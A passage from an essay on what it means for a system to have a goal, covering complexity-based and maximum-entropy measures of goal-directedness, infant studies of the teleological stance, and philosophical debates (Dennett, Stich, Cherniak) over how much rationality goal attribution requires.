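- ζ is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. It plays the part of the agent's initial beliefs.
- E(π) is the expected utility of following π, calculated with U and ζ.
- K(π′) is the Kolmogorov complexity of π′, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. K(U) is the same for the utility function.
- ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a standard distribution that makes environments more probable the shorter the programs that generate them.
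- D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attributed beliefs are from this standard. It is the average number of extra bits someone would need to record experiences drawn from ζ₀ with a code designed for ζ.

So any policy that does as well as π must take at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the unusual part of the beliefs combined. If g is large, a short description of what the agent wants and believes replaces a long description of what it does. This definition pairs the goal with the beliefs, as does the model by McGregor, timorl and Virgo.

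This deals with Shah's trick. The condition covers every policy that does at least as well as π, including π itself, so π's length must be at least K(U) + g. If U just rewards the system for doing what π does, we can turn a program for U into a program for π by trying each action and picking the one that scores 1. So π can't be much longer than U, and g has to be small. The twitching robot fails because its whole policy is only a few bits long. The random table is very long, but for any ordinary goal a short program would do about as well, and the condition applies to that program too.

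Efficiency matters because of this comparison with rival policies. If a policy does badly, many rivals do at least as well, and some of them are probably short. As the policy improves, it outperforms the short ones.

A short proof shows that a higher score means higher expected utility. Let π₁ and π₂ be two policies scored with the same U and ζ, and let g₁ and g₂ be the highest values of g they can reach. Let C stand for D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U), and suppose g₁ is greater than g₂.

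1. π₂ can't reach g₁. So there is some policy π that does at least as well as π₂ and is shorter than C + g₁.
2. π₁ does reach g₁. So every policy that does at least as well as π₁ has a length of C + g₁ or more.
3. π is too short for that, so it does worse than π₁.
4. π₂ does no better than π, and π does worse than π₁. Therefore π₂ has lower expected utility than π₁.

The proof assumes that the two policies share a goal and a prior, but the definition only requires that some suitable pair of goal and prior exists. If two agents get their scores from different pairs, the one with the higher score needn't be better at anything in particular. Because E uses the attributed beliefs, the score reflects how efficient an agent is relative to those beliefs, so an agent with a mistaken but fairly ordinary prior can score highly while doing badly in the real world.

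Nobody could calculate the score for a real system, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a short rival program counts as simple however long it would take to choose a move. Kosoy calls this version "unbounded" for that reason.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a measure that is easier to calculate. It is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices using a proposed utility function than by guessing at random.

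An observer who knows only the goal doesn't know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct a model agent for each achievable level of expected utility. Each model is the most random policy that achieves its level, so it adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the degree of success. For a single choice, the model picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β measures how reliably the model picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. The observer uses whichever model best predicts the real system. The system's score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the system's choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

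Take an agent with two possible actions, worth 1 and 0, that picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The model picks the better action with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), which is 0.9 when β = ln 9, or about 2.2. The average log-probability of the agent's choices is then

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33.

Random guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. This equals ln 2 minus the entropy of the agent's choice. An agent that always picks the better action scores ln 2, or about 0.69, so this agent gets a little over half the maximum. One that picks the better action 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. At 60 per cent the score is only 0.02, so an agent that leans slightly towards its goal scores almost the same as one with no goal.

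The score corresponds to the saving in Dennett's noisy images. If every turn matters equally, the score for the mouse that takes 225 wrong turns at 900 junctions is about 170 bits, the amount an observer saves by knowing about the cheese. The score would be the same whether the mistakes were scattered or all happened at left turns, because this calculation uses only the goal and the overall success rate.

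An agent that picks the better action only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. For the same reason, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score for the goal of obtaining it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They see the score as a measure of how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistent success. They also mention a version that makes the score negative when a policy does worse than random choice, which would give the 10 per cent chooser −0.37, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. The signed version seems better for identifying what the mouse is trying to do. With the unsigned version, the goal-directedness score rises with efficiency only among agents that do better than chance.

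Rescaling the utilities doesn't change a system's score on this measure, because a smaller β makes up for larger utilities. Older methods that fix β at 1 lack this property, and would score the mouse as more goal-directed towards cheese worth 2 than towards cheese worth 1. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so the measure doesn't count the lectern, which has no choices to predict, as goal-directed.

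When nobody knows what a system might want, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of utility functions and keep the one that scores highest. Shah's trick then becomes a problem again, because if utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as the system's position on a grid. This works for a mouse in a maze but not for every system. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little, because producing text is all it does.

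They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They first tested policies that move at random some fraction of the time. The score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 with one random move in ten, 0.20 with five in ten, and close to zero with nine in ten. An optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, so even a little randomness seems to lower the score a lot. This is probably because the model assumes that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, and an agent that moves at random beside a cliff makes both. The same policy would fit the agents of Orseau and colleagues very well, since their model treats all mistakes alike. How much an inefficient act counts against having a goal therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the observer expects.

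In the second experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal became easier. As the goal region grew from one square to two, three and four, the score went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Apart from the small rise at the end, MacDermott and colleagues expected this, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those in particular.

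They also prove that the measure can't always distinguish a means from an end. If a system can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore apply the measure without waiting a week, but a high score for a goal doesn't show that the system wants it for its own sake.

The scores also depend on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then visit different parts of a grid and get completely different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes to its environment might separate its true goals from those that predict its behaviour only in familiar situations, but they leave this to future work.

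### Why efficiency counts for more than accomplishment

These definitions require a system to affect its goal only enough for an observer to detect the goal. The system needn't be able to reach the goal often or in many different circumstances. People usually explain a weak chess player's losses by saying that she knows less about chess, not that she cares less about winning.

The maximum entropy measure can give a high score to a mouse that rarely gets the cheese. Suppose turning left gives the mouse a 1 per cent chance of getting the cheese, and turning right gives it none. A mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score of 0.69, because it always takes the better option and rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. If the chance falls from 1 per cent to zero, the score also falls to zero, although the mouse may be behaving exactly as before.

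Rajcic and Søgaard object to this last result. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching hard for cheese and a mouse just wandering get the same score, so they argue that the measure doesn't distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it. They make a similar point about a maze with a black hole in place of the cheese, where the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it turns. This is a fair objection to anyone who reads a score of zero as showing that the mouse doesn't want cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues don't read it that way. They describe the measure as the evidence that certain variables provide about a system's goals, and say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

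Efficiency matters much more because every inefficient act, like the mouse's wrong turns, is an exception to what the goal predicts. Each exception makes the explanation longer or less accurate, and therefore weaker compared with rival explanations. An agent that picks its better option 60 per cent of the time may want that option as much as one that picks it every time, but knowing what the first agent wants hardly helps to predict its choices.

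Whether a mistaken agent counts as inefficient depends on whether the observer judges it by its beliefs or by the actual environment. Kosoy's definition uses the beliefs attributed to the agent. Orseau and colleagues allow for agents with imperfect models of their environment, but the agents in their grid know where everything is. The maximum entropy measure uses the real probabilities, given what the system can observe, so an agent that has confused the two actions gets a lower score, or the same score for the wrong reason.

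Some AI systems are inefficient by design. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of actions instead of looking for the single best one. The hope is that such a system could run a successful paperclip factory without trying to turn the whole universe into paperclips. If there are 100 possible actions and exactly one is best, a maximiser scores ln 100, or about 4.6, on the maximum entropy measure. A quantilizer that picks evenly from the top ten can score at most ln 100 − ln 10, or about 2.3, so it counts as no more than half as goal-directed, even if its designers gave it the same utility function.

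## Attributing goals by efficiency without attributing beliefs

To judge whether an agent is efficient relative to its beliefs, an observer has to work out what it believes. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think infants can skip this step. On their account, an infant who watches something move looks at where it ends up and what is in the way, and judges whether the movement was a sensible way to get there. This lets the infant attribute a goal without attributing any beliefs.

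Csibra and Gergely call this the teleological stance, because it explains an action by the outcome that follows it. Their 1998 paper, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, compares two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. The first, "To get to the other side", refers only to the far side of the road, which anyone can see, so a person can give it without any idea of what goes on in a chicken's mind. The second, "It wanted to be on the other side", refers to a desire that the chicken had before it set off.

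### The principle of rational action

Csibra and Gergely's stance relates an action, a goal state and physical constraints such as walls and distances. Under the principle of rational action, a goal state explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable way to reach that state within the constraints, which for them generally means the most efficient way. In Dennett's version, efficiency depends on the agent's beliefs, while in theirs it depends on the world as it is, or at least as the observer sees it.

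An observer who knows any two of the three elements can infer the third. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, describe all three inferences. Take a ball that travels to a box on the other side of a wall:

- *Inferring the action.* An observer who knows that the ball is heading for the box, and sees the wall, can predict a jump. If someone takes the wall away, the ball should go straight.
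- *Inferring the goal.* An observer who sees the ball jump the wall, but doesn't see it land, can ask which end state would make the jump an efficient move. Reaching the box would.
- *Inferring the constraint.* An observer who sees the ball jump on its way to the box, while a screen hides the ground below, can infer that there is a wall behind the screen.

The inference to the goal is the least secure, because the efficiency principle rules out many goals but usually leaves more than one. For example, the ball's jump is also an efficient way to reach the patch of floor just past the wall, or to get away from where it started.

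### The circle that jumped over nothing

Infants can't report what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. Infants look less and less at a repeated event, a decline psychologists call habituation, and tend to look longer at a later event that surprises them.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used this method with one-year-olds. One group watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle and touched a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with no rectangle between the circles. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the infants two kinds of approach, one in which the small circle went straight to the large one and one in which it made its old jump over empty space.

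The infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the old jump than at the straight path. If they had remembered only the movement, they should have found the straight path more interesting, because it was new. The control group looked equally long at both.

The control group had also seen the small circle reach the large one every time, so seeing where it ended up was not enough to produce the expectation. The principle of rational action explains the difference between the groups. Jumping when there is no obstacle is an inefficient way to reach the large circle, so the control infants had no reason to treat reaching it as the goal or to expect a straight path later.

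Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, describes the main result as extensively replicated, with similar findings at 9 and 6.5 months. Liu and colleagues (2019) also report that infants between 6 and 12 months look longer when someone takes a roundabout route even though a shorter one was available.

It is less clear that the infants attributed any mental states. The 1995 paper concluded that they had taken Dennett's intentional stance. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely pointed out that infants who considered only the obstacle and the large circle would behave the same way, though they admitted they couldn't rule out mental attribution. They suggested testing children with autism, who often have difficulty with tasks that require them to attribute beliefs. If judging efficiency is just a shortcut within a theory of mind, these children should have difficulty with the circles too.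 Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had yet run the experiment.

The small circle had no goal, since it was an animation programmed by the experimenters. The experiment is therefore evidence about how infants attribute goals, not evidence that moving efficiently gives a thing a goal. Infants also attribute goals to boxes, balls and robots, and Csibra and Gergely found that infants do so even without evidence that the object started moving by itself. Attributing goals this way presumably serves infants well because most things they see taking efficient routes round obstacles are people and animals.

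### Hidden barriers and impossible movements

If infants relate the three elements, they should be able to infer one they haven't seen. Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003) tested this in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*. Infants saw an action that stopped before reaching its goal in one experiment, and an action with the place where an obstacle might be hidden from view in the other. The researchers concluded from the infants' looking times that one-year-olds infer both the unseen goal and the hidden barrier. The ability seems to develop between 9 and 12 months.

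The hidden-barrier result is the more impressive one. An infant might learn from experience that things go straight when nothing is in the way, but to infer a barrier from a jump, the infant has to treat the jump as something that needs a reason.

Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, replicated the experiment on unseen goals with a different animation. A large blue ball chased a small red one towards a barrier with a gap in it. The blue ball was too big for the gap, so it swerved round the barrier, and both balls disappeared into a black area. In a control version, the red ball moved in the same way but the blue ball didn't chase it. The infants who saw the chase seemed to work out how it would probably end. This supports the claim that infants can infer an unseen goal, but Wagner and Carey did not repeat the experiment with the hidden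 barrier.

Infants may judge efficiency by the length of the path or by the effort it takes, and the shortest path doesn't always take the least effort. Suppose the direct way to a toy is 2 metres long but goes through a gap so narrow that squeezing through takes as much effort as walking another 4 metres. The way round is 5 metres. The direct way is shorter, but it takes as much effort as walking 6 metres, so the way round is more efficient in terms of effort. Csibra and Gergely report that infants don't necessarily prefer the shorter path in such cases, citing a poster they presented in 1998 and a later paper by Gergely. They also report that infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient.

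Infants know little about how much effort a movement takes. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (*Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, 2008) found that infants attribute goals even to movements that no human body could make, as long as the movements are physically efficient. An infant who knew how arms work would presumably reject such a movement, however short it was. Csibra and Gergely explain that infants start with rough substitutes for effort, such as path length and the number of steps, and correct them as they learn about bodies. Infants therefore seem to track effort as well as they can estimate it. Whether an action looks efficient depends on both the action and what the observer knows about the effort it takes.

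### Can an inefficient thing have a goal?

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the infants in the 1995 study had attributed a goal but denied that rationality was involved. They argued that infants expect a thing with a goal to adjust its movements when circumstances change. For example, it shouldn't turn left if its target turns right. They called this motor competence and thought rationality was a concept for adults. Gergely and Csibra (1997), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, replied that this was only a less precise version of their own account. They have a point, because it's hard to say which adjustments are appropriate without some idea of which movements are good ways to reach the target.

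Premack and Premack's other, more serious objection is that if a thing must be rational to have a goal, nothing could pursue a goal irrationally. They imagine a ball that jumps much higher than the barrier requires, another that somersaults over it, and a little man who walks to his target backwards. An adult would probably say that all of them were trying to get there, but the principle's "if and only if", read literally, implies that none of them has a goal.

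The obvious repair is to make the principle a matter of degree, as Orseau and colleagues do, so that each wasted step counts against a goal without ruling it out. Schachner and Carey (2013) likewise treat inefficient movement as evidence against a possible goal. They also raise the harder case of dance and ritual, which people everywhere watch without much difficulty. A dancer who crosses the stage in a series of turns takes a very inefficient route to the other side. Every turn is efficient if the dancing is itself the goal, but the circle that jumps over nothing would also be perfectly efficient if its goal were to jump. The observer needs some reason to accept such a goal for the dancer and not for the circle. Otherwise, Shah's twitching robot would also count as having a goal.

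### What the observer gains and loses

The main advantage of the stance is that an observer can use it without a theory of mind. It also works for actions the observer has never seen or performed. By contrast, learning which movements usually lead to which outcomes takes repeated exposure, and imagining oneself performing an action requires the ability to perform it. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, note that infants understand jumping over barriers and climbing hills months or years before they can do either.

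Csibra and Gergely think that even adults usually explain actions without considering beliefs. People's beliefs mostly match the facts, so an observer who uses the facts directly will get the same answer with less work. Csibra and Gergely compare beliefs to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians introduced so that every real number would have a square root. An observer can explain why someone walks round a wall without attributing a true belief about the wall to them, just as one can add 5 and 3 without writing 5 as 5 + 0i.

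The stance fails when the agent is mistaken. In a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a doll in a box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the doll to another box. Sally comes back and goes to the box where she left the doll. To an observer who considers only the facts, and not Sally's beliefs, she seems either to be looking for the doll inefficiently or to want something else from the empty box. For the same reason, the man at the closed café looked like someone catching a bus.

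Attributing goals without beliefs also has a practical disadvantage, because an observer who knows only an agent's goals and constraints can change what the agent does only by changing the constraints. Such an observer could stop the man by blocking the pavement, whereas one who also attributes beliefs could just tell him that the café has closed.

Csibra and Gergely think that children solve the problem by keeping the principle and applying it to the world as the agent believes it to be, which makes Sally's search efficient again. But the observer can then make almost any action look efficient by attributing a strange enough belief. An observer who uses only the facts has fewer explanations to choose from, and the right one is sometimes not among them.

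### Butterfill's questions

Ayesha breaks an egg on purpose, and Beatrice drops hers by accident. Their movements may look similar and have the same result, but only Ayesha had the goal of breaking an egg. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill uses this example in his lecture notes *Pure Goal Ascription* to ask how an observer who knows nothing about mental states could tell the difference. The observer needs a relation between actions and outcomes that is easy to detect and that reliably holds when, and only when, the outcome is the goal. Causation doesn't meet this requirement, because Beatrice also caused her egg to break, and some people try to break an egg and fail.

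Efficiency works better, but Butterfill points out that it can't just mean using the least energy. Throwing a cup at the sink takes less energy than walking over and putting it in, yet people who want a cup in the sink usually walk over. He suggests also considering how likely each action is to succeed.

Side effects cause more trouble. A woman who crosses a room to stand beside a friend also gets further from the front of the room, and her walk is an efficient way to do that too. Butterfill proposes considering only outcomes that agents of her kind typically want. This rules out most side effects, but also unusual goals. Csibra and Gergely themselves stress that people pursue goals as remote from survival as climbing Mount Everest.

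Butterfill's main worry is that efficiency is a good guide to goals only if the observer can judge it about as well as the agent can achieve it. A beginner may see no point in a strong chess player's best moves, and a strong player watching a beginner may expect moves the beginner would never find. Csibra and Gergely answer that infants use rough substitutes for efficiency, such as path length, but Butterfill thinks this makes detecting goals too complicated.

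He himself proposes that observers run their planning in reverse. An outcome G counts as the goal of an action a, relative to a planning mechanism M, if M would select a to produce G. The observer's motor system starts with several possible outcomes, predicts the movements each would require, and drops those whose predictions fail. If observer and agent plan in similar ways, they will make similar compromises between effort and reliability.

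They will also make similar mistakes, so this proposal weakens the tie between goals and efficiency. The action no longer has to be the best one available, only the one that a certain planner would choose. Butterfill then suggests that infants may conceive of goals this way, so that being a goal just is standing in this relation to a planner. He thinks such a conception could be useful even if only roughly true. To define what agents' goals really are, the proposal would need to specify whose planner matters. An agent's goals would depend on who is observing if the planner is the observer's, and the definition would be partly structural if the planner is the agent's.

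The evidence on infants is mixed. *Goals and Targets* describes experiments with "sticky mittens", which let 3-month-olds pick up objects before they can grasp. Infants who had played in the mittens showed signs of understanding the goal of another person's reach, and infants who hadn't did not. This suggests that planning ability matters, but it's hard to see how an infant could plan the movements of a circle on a screen.

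Butterfill suggests that infants watching the circles may detect only a target, the thing the movement is directed at, and not what the agent is trying to do to it. He calls this a guess. The hidden barrier counts against it, because an infant who detected only a target couldn't obviously infer that there was a wall on the way.

### Flexible goal attribution

Someone reaching for a tap is probably going to turn the water on if it is off, and off if it is running. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, use such cases to argue that attributing goals requires using context flexibly. They are criticising a theory by Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, which holds that infants track beliefs in simple situations with a fast system that has a fixed set of rules. In that theory, a movement's goal is roughly the outcome that movements of its type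 have brought about in the past. Michael and Christensen reply that the same movement can serve many goals.

They consider whether Butterfill and Apperly could borrow the teleological stance, and conclude that it is too flexible for that purpose because it sets no limit on what an observer may take into account. In one experiment they cite, 14-month-olds saw an adult turn on a light with her forehead, and distinguished between cases where her hands were free and cases where they were restrained. Path length alone can't explain this, because the infants had to know that people normally use their hands for such things.

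Other experiments they cite show that efficiency isn't the only evidence infants use. Luo and Baillargeon repeatedly showed 5-month-olds a box that moved by itself towards a cone. Some infants saw only the cone, while others also saw a cylinder that the box never approached. When the infants later saw both objects together, only those who had already seen the cylinder expected the box to go to the cone again. Moving to the cone was a sensible way to reach it in both cases, so the cylinder's presence made the difference. Luo also found that 10-month-olds attribute no preference to an agent who believes, truly or falsely, that there is only one object to choose from.

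Csibra and Gergely can accept much of this. They agree that infants also learn from an agent's choices, and they never claimed that efficiency was the only way to attribute goals. They cite studies in which infants identified a goal from an efficient action, then used that goal to predict which of two objects the agent would choose next. They report that when efficiency and past choices point to different goals, infants tend to rely on efficiency.

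Butterfill and Apperly have a harder choice between adding special rules for goals and giving up the sealed-off system. One such rule could be that the infant identifies a goal from the agent's gaze and keeps attributing it until the context changes. Michael and Christensen expect such rules to multiply as new cases come up. They favour giving up the sealed-off system and allowing that infants combine whatever they know about objects, causes and particular people. The teleological stance is compatible with this if it is taken to mean only that infants can attribute goals without attributing beliefs, not that they always do.

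## The case for a weaker rationality assumption

Dennett's observer and Csibra and Gergely's infants both expect an agent to choose a sensible way of getting what it wants. Stich objects that people often fail to do this, yet we still attribute beliefs and desires to them.

One of his examples is an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his ship into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand. Or perhaps he saw an asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, and in both the astronaut fails to draw a conclusion that follows from what he believes. A perfectly rational agent would never do that, so an observer who attributes beliefs only to perfectly rational agents can't give either explanation.

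Desires raise a similar problem because, under Dennett's second principle, agents have only the desires they ought to have. Smith knows one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys the bar at the checkout and eats it. Brown collects spiders and spends his holiday looking for one in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes hot weather. He isn't irrational, but it would be odd to say he ought to want the spider.

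Psychologists have also studied bad reasoning in the laboratory. In the selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get it wrong. In a later paper, Stich reports that people do just as badly with envelopes as with cards, but much better when the rule is about something more realistic. So their mistakes follow a pattern, which psychologists describe by saying what people believe and how they reason from it. This research would make no sense if only ideally rational systems had beliefs.

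### A hard line and a soft line

Stich finds two answers to this problem in Dennett's work, sometimes in the same paper. On the hard line, only ideally rational systems have beliefs and desires, and people come close enough to the ideal that the difference matters little. When someone contradicts himself, no coherent description of his beliefs exists, and the observer has to fall back on the design stance. On the soft line, the observer starts with a theory of ideal agents and then works out variants with particular defects of memory or reasoning. The observer uses the variant that best predicts a person's behaviour to determine what that person believes.

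Evolution could support the hard line if it had made people nearly ideal. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to believe that all similar berries are poisonous, even if most are safe. This example is weaker than it looks, because avoiding the berries doesn't require a false belief. Suppose that one similar berry in twenty is poisonous, that eating a poisonous one does the animal 100 units of harm, and that missing a safe one does it 1. Eating a berry then has an expected harm of 5 units, so a rational animal would avoid them all while correctly believing that each is probably safe.

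Stich's other, stronger reply is that even where selection favours true beliefs, it needn't favour rational ways of forming them, since an invalid method may give the right answer in most of the situations a creature meets. Dennett could avoid this by defining rational methods as whatever methods selection favours, which would make every healthy evolved creature rational by definition. But an observer could then no longer use logic or decision theory to predict what a creature will do, and would have to study its body, surroundings and history, which the intentional stance was meant to make unnecessary.

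Stich prefers the soft line, and Dennett moved partly towards it in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*. He accepted there that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about how others actually think. He insisted that these corrections are added to a framework of ideal rationality, but Stich doubts that the framework contributes anything to the predictions.

### The lemonade seller

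Stich challenges Dennett's claim that people question an agent's rationality only after revising their view of its information or goals. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, and Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums. If Dennett were right, Stich would first suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

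Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that when someone points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush, and hand over the two cents. He will be surprised because he believed he had given the right change, and blush because he doesn't want to cheat his customers. So an observer who blames the mistake on bad arithmetic still assumes that the boy has many sensible beliefs and desires.

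This is true, but it does not refute Stich's point. The observer has explained the wrong change without revising either the boy's beliefs about coins or his goals. The explanation also makes its own predictions. If the boy is bad at sums, he should do better when the price is a round number, and some of his mistakes should favour the customer, whereas a cheat's mistakes would nearly always favour himself.

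Dennett allows that people predict one another's mistakes, as in his chess example, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". But he regards these predictions as loose generalisations about human weakness, and thinks that anyone who supported them rigorously would end up predicting from the design or physical stance.

It is hard to say how far the boy falls short of Dennett's standard, because Dennett never defined it. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes his answer to what rationality is: "I don't say." Dennett rules out only two candidates, logical consistency and believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. Leaving the standard undefined makes his position easier to defend, but it also makes the assumption less useful for prediction. Stich doubts that any general standard exists. He asks two questions that have no obvious answer,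 or even a very clear meaning: whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there.

### Judging others by ourselves

Stich's alternative drops the ideal altogether. On his account, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say, sincerely, "It is raining". One way such states can be similar is in the conclusions people draw from them. So we easily attribute beliefs to people who make the same mistakes we do, and we hesitate when their mistakes are strange to us.

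He illustrates this with two employees at a factory. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have known this, because the theorem connecting the two was proved only six months later. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He says he saw it and remembered the instructions, but that it never occurred to him to act on them.

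Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed, so both fell short of ideal rationality. But people would accept Oscar's excuse and look for a hidden motive behind Otto's. Stich's account explains the difference, because we can easily imagine being in Oscar's position but can hardly imagine being in Otto's.

The method is less helpful when the agent is very unlike the observer. A beginner who asks what she would play in a grandmaster's place will get most of the moves wrong. If she assumes instead that the grandmaster plays well, she can at least predict that he will beat her. Stich accepts that his method does not work for exotic minds. If the method were used to define having a goal, whether an agent has a goal would also depend on who is watching. Butterfill's proposal about planning had the same difficulty.

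Stich's account isn't purely behavioural either, because he takes beliefs to be internal states that help to cause what people do. If brains turned out not to contain states organised in the right way, his account would imply that there are no beliefs. On Dennett's account, people would still have beliefs after almost any such discovery.

### Minimal rationality

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) keeps a rationality assumption but requires much less of the agent. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "Fire!", and the opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes predicts this from what she wants and what she will believe, without assuming that she is a perfect reasoner.

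Cherniak calls an action "apparently appropriate" if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. He then compares three possible requirements for having beliefs and desires:

- *None.* The agent believes whatever it would agree to, and needn't act on any of it.
- *Ideal.* The agent would take all the actions that are apparently appropriate.
- *Minimal.* The agent would attempt some of the apparently appropriate actions, but not necessarily all.

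If having beliefs required no rationality, Holmes could predict only what his opponent would say, because she might believe that the photograph was about to burn, want badly to save it, and still stay in her chair. If it required ideal rationality, he would have to conclude that she had no beliefs at all as soon as she forgot something. Since people do predict each other's behaviour from beliefs and desires, Cherniak concludes that they must be assuming a level of rationality between these two.

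Cherniak's main argument against assuming ideal rationality is that every real agent has limited time and memory. Any belief has infinitely many logical consequences, and most of them are too long to state in a lifetime. Even a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe couldn't deduce them all. The limit still matters if we count only the useful consequences. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Many people have spent their lives wanting to know whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and their failure to find out doesn't show that they never accepted the axioms.

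It would also be irrational for an agent to try to meet the ideal. Someone crossing a road, for example, has more urgent things to do than stop and work out further consequences of her beliefs. Cherniak therefore distinguishes the ideal from what an agent ought to do given its limits, which is to draw the useful conclusions it can reach. People are forgetful and careless, so they fall short of even this standard, but they still have beliefs.

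### Whether "some" predicts anything

Requiring an agent to take only some of the appropriate actions is a very weak requirement. Suppose a creature chooses at random among ten actions, one of which is appropriate to the beliefs and desires an observer has made up for it. Over a thousand choices, it will take the appropriate action about a hundred times. Cherniak therefore also requires the agent to avoid enough of the inappropriate actions, which the random creature does not do. He calls this second requirement negative rationality.

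Even with this addition, an observer can't tell from the requirement which appropriate actions the agent will take. Cherniak gets predictions from two further theories. One ranks inferences by how hard they are for the agent, so the observer can expect the agent to make the easy ones. The other describes the agent's memory. A man who is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that his playing angers the landlord will almost certainly conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he learned about the landlord last month and isn't thinking about it now, he may well keep playing.

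These theories also answer Dennett's question about what could justify any particular standard below perfection. The standard depends on the agent's psychology, so it can differ between a ten-year-old and an adult without being arbitrary. Dennett could reply that an observer who uses a theory of memory has moved to the design stance. But the observer still attributes mental states, because the theory predicts nothing about the trumpeter until the observer also specifies what the trumpeter believes and wants.

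Dennett wrote that our grounds for attributing beliefs to an agent weaken as we find more irrationality in it. Cherniak disagrees, at least for agents above the minimum level of rationality. If such an agent makes enough of the easier inferences, failing to make one that was beyond its reach doesn't count against its having beliefs. If the same is true of goals, an agent has to reach some threshold of efficiency to have a goal. Efficiency beyond that threshold doesn't give it the goal to any greater degree, though it may make the goal easier for an observer to detect.

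### The weak chess player

A defender of full rationality could try to explain all poor performance by false beliefs. The man who walked to the closed café was perfectly rational but misinformed, and perhaps a weak chess player is too.

Suppose that White can force checkmate in four moves by giving up a rook. A strong player sees this and wins. A weak player in the same position exchanges queens instead, and the game ends in a draw. Both know the rules, both can see the whole board, and both want to win. To keep the assumption that the weak player is rational, an observer might say that she falsely believed the exchange was her best move. This runs into difficulty:

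1. The rules and the position together logically imply that giving up the rook wins by force.
2. The weak player believes the rules and knows the position.
3. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that its beliefs imply.
4. So if she were perfectly rational, she would believe that giving up the rook wins.

If the observer attributes to the player the belief that the exchange was better than the mate, the player's beliefs contradict each other, so she is still irrational, though now in her beliefs rather than her choice of move. Describing her as unsure doesn't help, because by the laws of probability, anyone who is certain of the rules and the position must also be certain of whatever they imply. She could rationally be unsure how Black will reply, but the mate works against every reply.

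She lacks the computation to find the mate. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, the seven half-moves of the mate allow 30⁷ sequences, or about 22 billion. Checking one a second would take nearly 700 years. A strong player finds the mate because she can ignore almost all of the sequences.

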